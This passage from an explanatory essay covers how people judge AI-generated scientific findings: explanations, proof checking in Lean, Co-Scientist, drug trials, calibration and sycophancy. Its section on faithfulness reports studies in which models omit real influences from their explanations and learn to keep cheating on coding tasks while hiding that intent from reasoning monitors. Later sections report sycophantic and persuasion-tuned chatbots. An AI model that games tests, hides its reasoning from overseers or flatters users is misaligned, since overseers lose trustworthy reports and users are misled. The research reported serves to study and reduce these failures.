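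Some features of a text do help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 participants in which explanations increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. But people relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions are a useful warning because a model may be more likely to produce them when it is wrong. If a developer removed them without correcting the answers, the text would read better but readers would lose that warning.

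Reading explanations also takes attention from other evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a small study in which people planned shifts with an AI's advice while researchers tracked their eye movements. Several participants welcomed the explanations and said they made them more willing to act. But the explanations did not significantly change how much advice people accepted, how confident they were, or how much trust in the system they reported on a questionnaire. People did look more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging.

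### Reasons that make checking cheaper

Suppose an AI reports that 8,051 is not a prime number. A person could confirm this slowly by trying possible divisors. If the AI adds that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anybody can check the claim with one multiplication. The check works whether or not the reader trusts the AI, finds the explanation well written or knows how the AI found the factors. A wrong answer could not come with an explanation that passes this check, so the fraction in Bayes's theorem is enormous here.

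Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They say most experiments had found no benefit because most explanations don't allow this. For example, a person who sees a heat map over a photograph of a mole still has to decide for themselves whether the mole is a melanoma.

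In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested the related idea that people accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort, and would check it if that were easier. In five studies, 731 participants tried to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. In some conditions the AI also highlighted its route. This made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve about as quickly themselves. In hard mazes, following the highlighted route was much less work than solving the maze, and people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Over-reliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money a right answer would earn.

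This could explain some of the earlier disappointing results. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos mentions an experiment in which people could check an AI's reading of a passage either by reading the passage or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Both took about the same effort, and people simply accepted the AI's answer. The screeners at MIT Solve were in a similar position. To check a narrative's claim that a venture was unlikely to reach enough patients, they would have had to read the application carefully, which was the work the advice might have saved them.

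Explanations in an expert's own terms can help a little. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an AI that could support its predictions with the features a dermatologist would look for. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with the explanation added. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles identified correctly. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well. A dermatologist can look at the lesion and see whether a named feature is there. The overall gain could have come from such checks, or from simply agreeing more often with the AI, which was more accurate than the dermatologists were.

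A different approach, called evaluative AI, gives people evidence for and against each option and lets them draw the conclusion. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested it with people who were reporting illegal content online. Evaluative AI led to more accurate decisions and better handling of the AI's errors than ordinary explanations did, but it did not reliably improve the reasons people wrote in their reports. In the trials where the AI made no error, the median decision took about 16% longer with evaluative AI than with ordinary explanations (236 seconds versus 204). An extra half minute matters little when somebody is deciding whether to build a pilot plant, but it might matter more to a moderator with a queue of hundreds of posts.

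Some people avoid explanations when knowing the reason might cost them money. Chan (2026) found this in *Preference for Explainable AI*, with participants who played lenders.

For a new finding, the best explanation in Fok and Weld's sense would point to something easy to test. If an AI predicts that a compound will bind well to a protein, it could add that changing the group at one end should abolish the effect, which gives a chemist an experiment that could prove the AI wrong. If it said only that the compound's shape complements the protein's pocket, the chemist might be convinced but would not have been given a test. Most discovery problems have no equivalent of the multiplication that settles the matter for 8,051, so an explanation can reduce the work of checking but seldom eliminate it.

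### Teaching people the pattern

The most ambitious explanations enable people to make the judgement themselves. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked inside the program's network for ideas that human players did not yet use.

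The researchers began with the network's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes for each position. They defined a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers that separates the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from worse alternatives. To find concepts that might be new, they compared the network's activity in AlphaZero's own games with its activity in games between strong humans, and kept directions that the human games did not account for well. To test whether each concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions. Most of the candidate concepts failed this test.

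Four leading grandmasters then worked through positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. They chose moves unaided, studied AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, and then chose moves in new positions based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first. The researchers gave them no verbal explanation, and the concepts had no names. The grandmasters learned from well-chosen examples, much as the ophthalmologists and laypeople in Vancouver learned to sort retinas by sex.

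The experiment had only four grandmasters and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier positions. But unlike the other experiments in this section, it measured how well people did without AI advice in the final stage, so the grandmasters could not have improved by deferring to the AI.

Chess is also unusually suited to learning from an AI's examples, because AlphaZero was undoubtedly better than human players and could generate as many examples as needed. A chemist who studied the compounds an AI ranked highest might learn only the AI's mistakes, unless somebody had already made and tested enough of those compounds to show that the pattern was real.

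### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Schut and colleagues took their concepts from the network itself, but a narrative explanation is not guaranteed to be connected to the process that produced the recommendation. An explanation is faithful if it describes that process accurately, and people can find an unfaithful explanation plausible. The written reasons in Xu's experiments were very unlikely to be faithful, because one neural network made the diagnosis and a separate language model then wrote an argument for it.

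Even when the same model gives both an answer and an explanation, the explanation can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models a few worked multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always (A), followed by a new question. The models then chose (A) more often for the new question, even when it was wrong. In another version, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 points. The models' explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern or the suggestion, and instead gave reasons for the favoured answer based on the question's content.

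Newer models that write out their reasoning at length before answering have the same weakness to some degree. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints about the answer into questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

An unfaithful reason can still be true. In 2025, other Anthropic researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59, and found one pathway that approximated the sum and another that computed its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one. That method is correct and anyone can use it to confirm the answer, so a person who only wants the sum is no worse off.

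Faithfulness matters when people use the stated reason to judge whether the system will be right in other cases. The network that Lang and colleagues studied predicted low haemoglobin partly from pale vessels and partly from eyeliner. If a language model had justified those predictions by citing only the pale vessels, a doctor could have confirmed from each photograph that the vessels were pale. The doctor would have had no warning that the predictions might fail in a clinic where patients wear no make-up. Discovering that would require changing the eyeliner and checking whether the prediction changed, as Lang and colleagues did. Turpin's experiment similarly compares what a model does after a change with what it writes about its reasons.

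Training can make stated reasons less faithful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and went on cheating. They therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a similar result from a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anybody who monitored the run only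 by reading the reasoning could have concluded that the model was behaving much better.

The same could happen less directly. If a developer trained a discovery system on whether reviewers accepted its proposals, the system would probably learn to give reasons that reviewers like, and a cue such as eyeliner would be among the first to disappear from its explanations. Reviewers would see fewer bad reasons, but the recommendations might still depend on those reasons.

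## Checking a finding before paying for it in full

People who can test a recommendation directly don't have to worry about whether the reasons given for it are the real ones. Some tests take far more time and resources than others. A computer can check a mathematical proof in minutes and a laboratory can try a drug on cells within weeks, but a drug company may need years and hundreds of patients to learn whether the drug helps anybody. When each test takes more time and resources, people can test fewer ideas, and it matters more how they choose which ones to test.

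### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the manuscripts cover roughly 9% of them. A laboratory that paid for 4,000 experiments to get 372 useful results might well go bankrupt. In mathematics the failures cost little, provided that someone can cheaply tell them from the successes.

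Checking a long proof the traditional way is slow, because a specialist may need months to referee it. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck", in which no researcher can personally verify everything their work depends on. The article presents Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, as a remedy. A mathematician writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean, and each step of the proof must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step, regardless of the author's reputation or the quality of the prose, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

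Translating a proof into Lean used to take so much work that few mathematicians did it, but AI has changed that too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) links to step-by-step directions that mathematicians who pay for a leading AI model can use to check their own papers.

About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, explains that this doesn't mean Lean has confirmed 45% of the results, because the kernel guarantees only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one in the paper. According to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) reproduced on Mastodon, 290 theorems have Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem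 in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, so the code does not confirm the full result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and had attached whatever code it had.

A subtler mismatch occurs when a mistake in a definition means that no object satisfies it. A theorem about all such objects is then true but empty, and the kernel will accept it. A proof can also rest on an extra assumption that nobody has proved. These risks are greater when an AI wrote the code, because a system trained to produce code that Lean accepts may learn to do so without proving what its users wanted. A person therefore still has to read the definitions and the statement, and check the list of assumptions that Lean can print. For a hundred-page proof, that may mean reading a page or two closely instead of the whole proof. According to Xena, nobody had yet run such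 tests systematically on the OpenAI release.

The kernel itself can be wrong. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a proof of something false. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in his talk *Lean* (2026) that users can guard against this by exporting a proof and checking it with a separate program. Both programs would then need the same fault to accept a false proof, which is much less likely if different people wrote them.

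OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after publishing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean code helps prevent errors, because there was only one mistake and a manuscript picked at random had a 55% chance of having no code. A stronger reason to think it helps is that Lean's kernel catches the kind of sign error that a tired referee misses.

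A reader can build on a properly checked theorem without understanding the proof and with almost no trust in its author. The check doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. Thang Luong, who leads work on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion" as machines produce results faster than people can absorb them.

### How Co-Scientist chooses what to test

Biology has no equivalent of the kernel that checks a mathematical proof. Google's Co-Scientist, a system of cooperating language-model programs that proposes scientific hypotheses, has to select which hypotheses to test before anyone has run an experiment. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how it does this through a tournament. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language. One program generates hypotheses from the published literature, another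 reviews them for errors and novelty, and a third compares them in pairs. Other programs merge and refine the winners, which then re-enter the tournament.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200 points. If hypothesis A has rating R_A and hypothesis B has rating R_B, the expected share of wins for A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

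A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. After each match, points move from the loser to the winner, with more points moving if the win was unexpected. The system compares top-ranked hypotheses through simulated debates of several rounds, and weaker ones through a single quick comparison.

In Co-Scientist, a language model writes a debate between ideas and then picks the winner, whereas in chess the rules settle who has won. A high rating therefore shows that the model consistently picks an idea, not that the idea is true. Gottweis and colleagues found that ratings rose the longer the system ran, across 203 research goals, with no sign of levelling off. This is some evidence of improvement, but the system produced the ratings itself.

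They also asked experts to rank outputs from Co-Scientist and three ordinary models for 11 goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5. The paper calls for larger studies to reach reliable conclusions.

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) states that the system uses most of its computation to verify hypotheses, including by comparing claims with the literature and with databases of chemicals and proteins. This is cheaper than an experiment and probably filters out a lot of nonsense. But it can't filter out an idea that a laboratory tried and abandoned without reporting it. Scientists seldom publish failures, and Gottweis and colleagues list the lack of negative results among the system's limitations.

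### What the drug tests found

The main test concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The researchers gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer and asked which drugs might have new uses. Oncologists picked five of the 30 top-ranked suggestions for leukaemia. In the laboratory, three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the survival of leukaemia cells.

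For a harder test, the researchers asked the system for drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia, even in preclinical work. Experts chose three from its list, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The researchers stress how selective it was. The table gives the concentration needed to inhibit each cell line by half, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cell line | Type | KIRA6 needed (nanomolar) |
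|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |
| TK6 | Not leukaemia | 180 |

KG-1a cells were 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as the comparison cells, TK6. But HL-60 and MOLM-13 were five to ten times less sensitive than TK6, so a dose strong enough to halve them would do more harm to TK6. If patients' cells resembled these, the drug could help only some patients, and doctors would need a way to tell which. KIRA6 is also a laboratory compound that no regulator has approved as a medicine, so doctors don't already know how safe it is, as they usually would with a repurposed drug.

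All of these tests were done on cells in dishes. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of AI systems that take part in experiments, classes the results as evidence for the hypotheses tested, not as evidence of clinical efficacy, and Gottweis and colleagues agree that cell tests can't replace preclinical and clinical work. Binimetinib, for example, stopped three of the four leukaemia lines at very low concentrations, but in an earlier phase 2 trial it had done little for patients whose leukaemia had resisted many treatments. Co-Scientist suggested using it at the start of treatment instead. The drug may work better then, but the cell results would have looked just as good if it didn't.

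It is hard to tell from the success counts how much credit the AI deserves. Four of the eight single drugs worked, which, if the eight are treated as a sample, is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. More importantly, plenty of drugs harm cells in a dish, and the experiment had no comparison group of drugs picked at random or by oncologists without the system. Without one, nobody can work out how much the ranking improved the odds. The oncologists' contribution is equally unclear, because nobody tested the 25 leading suggestions that they passed over.

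In a study of liver fibrosis, or scarring, Gary Peltz of Stanford chose two drugs from his own reading and Co-Scientist chose three. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay on AI and scientific testing, reports that neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's three did. The comparison is limited, because if two of five drugs work and luck alone decides who picked them, both will be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time.

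The cheapest check used an answer that already existed. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of bacterial DNA spread between species, and had not yet published. Within two days, Co-Scientist produced five explanations. The top-ranked one was the team's own, that the DNA borrows tails from different viruses to get into new hosts. Scientists could test other systems in the same way, at almost no cost, by posing questions they have answered but not yet published. They have to be careful about hints, though. *New Scientist* pointed out in 2025 that the system had been given an earlier paper by the team, which already described this DNA as stealing viral tails. Getting from that paper to the full explanation is still useful, but it is a smaller step than the headlines implied.

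### Which machine ideas scientists would pursue

In most laboratories, a scientist chooses what to test. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined that choice on a much larger scale than earlier work in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, first posted in June. They collected 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and used a language model to extract the puzzle each paper addressed, leaving out the authors' own hypotheses. They then had 26 models propose hypotheses for the same puzzles and sent the papers' authors five hypotheses each.

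Scientists rated each hypothesis on nine-point scales for its novelty, its feasibility, its likelihood of being true, and their willingness to pursue it. Of the 6,749 who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They were well placed to judge, since each was reading about a problem they had recently worked on. Average willingness to pursue a hypothesis fell around the middle of the scale.

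Scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended most on how likely they thought it was to be true. Other things equal, willingness rose by 0.31 points for each extra point of probability, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A hypothesis therefore had to be about two and a half points more novel to make up for being one point less probable. Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own published hypotheses. They considered such ideas more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel.

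Bao and colleagues read this as aversion to risk. It could equally be sensible under the threshold rule, but the survey did not cover the payoffs needed to check. Either way, if scientists mostly test the machine's familiar suggestions, they will learn little about how good its strange ones are.

The study also found that senior scientists were less willing to pursue AI ideas, even though they rated them no worse. The effect was small, with willingness differing by 0.16 points out of nine between the least and most cited scientists in a field. Nearly all of it came from the social sciences, where the gap was about half a point. In biology, chemistry and medicine, the gap was around a tenth of a point or less.

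The design limits what the study shows about trust. Everyone knew the hypotheses came from AI, and no scientist rated a colleague's ideas under the same conditions, so the results don't distinguish dislike of the ideas from dislike of their source. The scientists also only rated their willingness to run an experiment, without committing to run one.

Bao and colleagues tested whether language models could do the choosing instead by giving several of them the experts' task. The models' ratings never correlated with the experts' above 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement. They clustered in the upper middle of the rating scale, whereas experts marked weak ideas harshly. Two of the models also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, one by more than two points. When a model compared two ideas directly, as in Co-Scientist's tournament, it agreed with the scientist 53 to 61%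 of the time, and its preference could flip when the researchers reworded the question.

Reviewers for scientific conferences agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. A model that Bao and colleagues trained on scientists' ratings did a little better, reaching 69% for novelty in biology. But the model learned to predict what experts would say about an idea, and finding out whether the experts are right takes an experiment.

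Current models seldom suggest checking whether a popular idea is wrong, though a laboratory can save a great deal of money by learning this early. Scientists proposed that an expected effect was absent in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. In nine out of ten cases where the scientists had proposed no effect, none of the models did.

### A growing queue of untested ideas

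Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech (*AI in Science: Early Insights*, September 2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. These answers are self-reported, and a backlog can grow for other reasons, such as a cut in funding. But they fit the researchers' conclusion that speeding up the early stages of research moves the bottleneck to testing.

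A laboratory that can run 20 tests a year, in a field where 5% of ideas are good, can expect one success a year if it picks its tests at random. That is true whether it has 40 ideas waiting or 4,000, so an AI that only adds ideas doesn't help. If an AI instead ranks the ideas well enough to raise the success rate to 15%, the laboratory can expect three successes from the same 20 tests. When testing is scarce, then, nearly all of a discovery system's value comes from its ranking, which is the part with the weakest evidence behind it.

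The other remedy is to run more tests. Google DeepMind recommends that governments fund shared laboratory time and automated laboratories, and notes that the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a network of automated ones. The company sells the systems that produce the ideas, so it stands to benefit from this advice, but the advice is probably right. Robots will help only so much, because they don't make cells grow faster.

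For a few months, a paper seemed to provide excellent evidence on how AI and human judgement combine in this kind of work. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted it in November 2024. It described 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company that had introduced an AI tool for designing materials. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patent applications. The best scientists supposedly gained far more than the rest because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing. Leading economists praised the paper, and newspapers covered it.

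In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn, so its numbers can't be relied on. People who judge machine suggestions well may still gain the most from them, but the paper is no longer evidence for that.

Many careful people accepted the paper. Its results were precise and matched what readers already suspected, and nobody outside could look at the company's records because the company was anonymous. Readers were in much the same position as a manager who has a fluent recommendation and no way to test it. The same caution applies to companies' accounts of their own AI discoveries, which make up much of the published evidence on this subject.

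### Rentosertib, one stage at a time

Drug companies have long had to spend large sums on ideas that usually fail, and they do it in stages. Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is a useful case because AI contributed both the biological idea and the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs and which usually kills patients within a few years of diagnosis.

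Insilico's software ranked proteins by how strongly genetic data and published papers linked them to scarring, and it proposed one called TNIK. Drug researchers had already made compounds to block TNIK as possible cancer treatments, but using it as a target for lung scarring was new. A second program then generated structures that might fit the protein. The company says that getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months and that chemists had to make fewer than 80 molecules.

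| Stage | What the company put at risk | What it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cells and animals | About 18 months and fewer than 80 molecules to reach a candidate | Whether blocking TNIK reduces scarring outside the human body |
| Phase 1 | 78 healthy volunteers in the first trial | Which doses people tolerate and how the body handles the drug |
| Phase 2a | 71 patients for 12 weeks | Side effects in sick people, and a first hint of benefit |
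| Phase 3 | Years of work and a much larger budget | Whether the benefit is real and large enough to matter |

The phase 2a results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or to one of three dosing schedules. The trial's main purpose was to look for harm. Between 72 and 83% of patients on the drug had at least one side effect, compared with 71% of those on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

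The result that drew attention was the change in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Average capacity rose by 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo. When Insilico first announced the trial in November 2024, it reported a loss of 62.3 ml in the placebo group, so the published advantage over placebo is about a quarter smaller than the announced one.

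An advantage of 119 ml would matter to patients if it lasted. But the groups were small, and combining the two published margins of error gives a range from roughly −10 ml to 250 ml, so the trial doesn't quite rule out that the drug has no effect. The figure also comes from the best of three dosing schedules, and choosing the best result tends to overstate the effect.

An earlier drug for this disease, ziritaxestat from the company Galapagos, also seemed to protect lung capacity in a 12-week trial with 23 patients. Galapagos then tested it in two phase 3 trials with 1,306 patients, where it did not slow the disease, and stopped both trials in 2021.

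About 29% of drugs that entered phase 2 between 2011 and 2020 moved on to phase 3, and about 58% of those in phase 3 reached an application for approval, according to an American industry association. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) looked at whether molecules discovered with AI do better. In phase 1, 21 of 24 had succeeded, well above the usual rate of about half. In phase 2, four of ten had. If these results hold up in larger numbers, AI is already good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but not clearly better than people at working out which protein to target. The choice of protein is the unexplained finding here, and only trials in patients can test it.

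Insilico dosed the first patient in the phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026, according to its announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*. The company calls it the first phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Going ahead on the evidence from 71 patients is reasonable if the payoff is large enough. Because the drug was tested in stages, Insilico could have stopped after spending a small part of the full cost if the drug had poisoned volunteers or the patients' lungs had got worse.

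None of these stages required anyone to understand why the software ranked TNIK highly. The measurements of patients' lungs did not depend on how the protein had been chosen.

### Copper under Zambia

A mining company has no equivalent of a cell test, because it has to drill to find out what lies a kilometre down. Each hole samples a column of rock only a few centimetres wide. KoBold Metals, an American company founded in 2018, uses machine learning to decide where to look for metals and where to drill. Its backers include Breakthrough Energy Ventures, an investment fund founded by Bill Gates. KoBold raised $537 million in January 2025, bringing its total to about $1 billion, for projects in several countries.

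KoBold's best-known project is Mingomba, a copper deposit in northern Zambia. Earlier owners had drilled there for years, when the site was known as the extension of the neighbouring Lubambe mine, so headlines that credit AI with discovering it are wrong. KoBold agreed to put $150 million into the project in December 2022, and press reports at the time already included an estimate of 247 million tonnes of ore containing about 3.6% copper. That is about nine million tonnes of copper, and the ore is several times as rich as what most copper mines work today. Anyone who read the old drilling results could see that the site was promising.

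KoBold's software could give a better idea of the deposit's shape and of which parts were rich enough to mine first. The general method uses old drilling records, maps and measurements of the rock's magnetism and density to build many possible models of what is underground, all of which fit the data so far. The software then looks for the hole whose result would best show which models are wrong. Mern and Caers (2023), in *The Intelligent Prospector*, developed a version in which each result changes the choice of the next hole, and tested it on simulated deposits. Traditional drilling often follows a regular grid, and some of the holes only confirm what the geologists already thought.

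KoBold drilled at Mingomba after buying a stake and reported that the results supported a large, high-grade mine. The results are stronger evidence that the copper is there than that the AI helped. Good geologists with the same money and old records might have drilled equally useful holes, and nobody has tested this by drilling the site without the software. KoBold could make the AI's contribution clearer by publishing what its models and a geologist had each predicted for every hole before it was drilled. Finding a rich deposit where nobody had found copper before would be even more convincing.

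KoBold broke ground in 2026 on a mine with a planned cost of more than $2 billion, over ten times what it first committed to the project. By then the decision depended much less on trusting an algorithm than it would have in 2022, because there were cores of rock that any competent geologist could assay. But the cores do not help in assessing some of the largest remaining risks. Konkola, a nearby mine, is among the wettest in the world, and pumping water out of deep workings is expensive. The company expects to produce copper only in the 2030s, and drilling cannot show what the price will be then.

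## How an AI system presents its finding

Before anyone drills a hole or tests a drug on cells, someone has to decide whether the finding is worth testing. Often they have only the AI's report to go on. A report that gives honest odds helps them decide, but one written to persuade them can make a weak finding look strong.

### Confidence that matches the results

An adviser is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 40% of the picks it gives a 40% chance should succeed. Suppose the research director's AI had attached a probability to each of its 200 picks, 30 of which were good. The table compares a calibrated AI with an overconfident one that sorts the picks into the same three groups.

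| Picks | Good picks | Share that were good | Confidence stated by the calibrated AI | Confidence stated by the overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| 60 | 9 | 15% | 15% | 60% |
| 40 | 16 | 40% | 40% | 90% |

The director needs a probability above 20% to fund a pick without a pilot. With the calibrated figures, the director would fund only the 40 picks in the last row and earn 400. If the director believed the overconfident figures, they would fund all 200 picks and lose 500.

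Researchers often summarise such a table as the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between stated confidence and the share that were right, with larger groups counting for more:

error = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |stated confidence − share right|.

The calibrated AI has an error of 0 and the overconfident one an error of 36 percentage points. But anyone who has kept the table can correct the second AI by reading its "90%" as 40%. An AI that gave every pick 15% would be harder to correct, because it would be perfectly calibrated but its figures would not help the director choose between picks.

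The AI that always answers 15% lacks discrimination, the ability to tell good picks from bad. Counting ties as half, it has an AUC of 0.5, while both AIs in the table have an AUC of 0.75. If the laboratory could afford only 40 pilots, it would earn 468 by running them on the highest-ranked picks and 138 by drawing 40 of the 200 at random.

### What the model knows and what readers infer

A language model writes by giving each possible next piece of text a probability. When it answers a multiple-choice question, the probability it gives to its chosen letter is a measure of its internal confidence, which users don't normally see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this probability with how confident readers were in the answer after reading the model's explanation. They showed 122 people questions with answers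 and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers. On the multiple-choice questions, the readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers believed answers most when they began "I am sure", less when they began "I am somewhat sure", and least when they began "I am not sure". They also believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a single sentence giving the answer and a level of confidence. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence).

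Steyvers and colleagues then picked out the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers of these responses judged more accurately how likely the model was to be right, and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Few of them knew the subjects, and someone who learns that answer A is doubtful still has to work out whether B, C or D is right. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. A director who learns that a pick is doubtful can decline it or run a pilot, so wording that matches the model's confidence may help a director more than it helped the people in this experiment.

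Those models are old, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are still overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest, though reasoning models gave more finely graded estimates. An adviser that gives much the same confidence whatever the difficulty will show this pattern. If it always says 80%, it will be overconfident on tasks it gets right 60% of the time and underconfident on tasks it gets right 95% of the time. Findings without precedent are presumably among the hard tasks, so a buyer should expect the stated confidence to be too high.

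Training may discourage AI systems from expressing uncertainty. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) that the people whose ratings developers use to train models tend to mark down text that expresses uncertainty. Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing.

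### Flattery and persuasion

An AI can also gain people's trust by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people on personal conflicts, including some from participants' own lives. People whose AI took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

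Flattery can reduce trust in an AI when people can check the facts. In *Flattering to Deceive*, María Victoria Carro (2024) had one group answer factual questions with the standard ChatGPT and another with a version designed to agree with them. The second group trusted their AI less. Participants could look up the right answers, which is not possible for a finding without precedent, so flattery may well increase trust there.

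In three experiments with 3,285 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that agreeable chatbots made participants' political views more extreme and more certain, mainly through a one-sided choice of facts. Praise made the conversations more enjoyable but contributed less to the certainty. Participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased, which suggests they would not have thought to correct for the facts the chatbots left out.

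*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) uses a task closer to scientific discovery. 557 people tried to work out the hidden rule behind sets of three numbers, with an AI supplying further examples. People found the rule five times as often when the examples were drawn at random from all those that obeyed it as when they used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted their current guess, which made them more confident but no closer to the rule. People did about as badly with it as with one instructed to flatter.

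Developers can also make a model more persuasive on purpose. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

### What developers ask of their models

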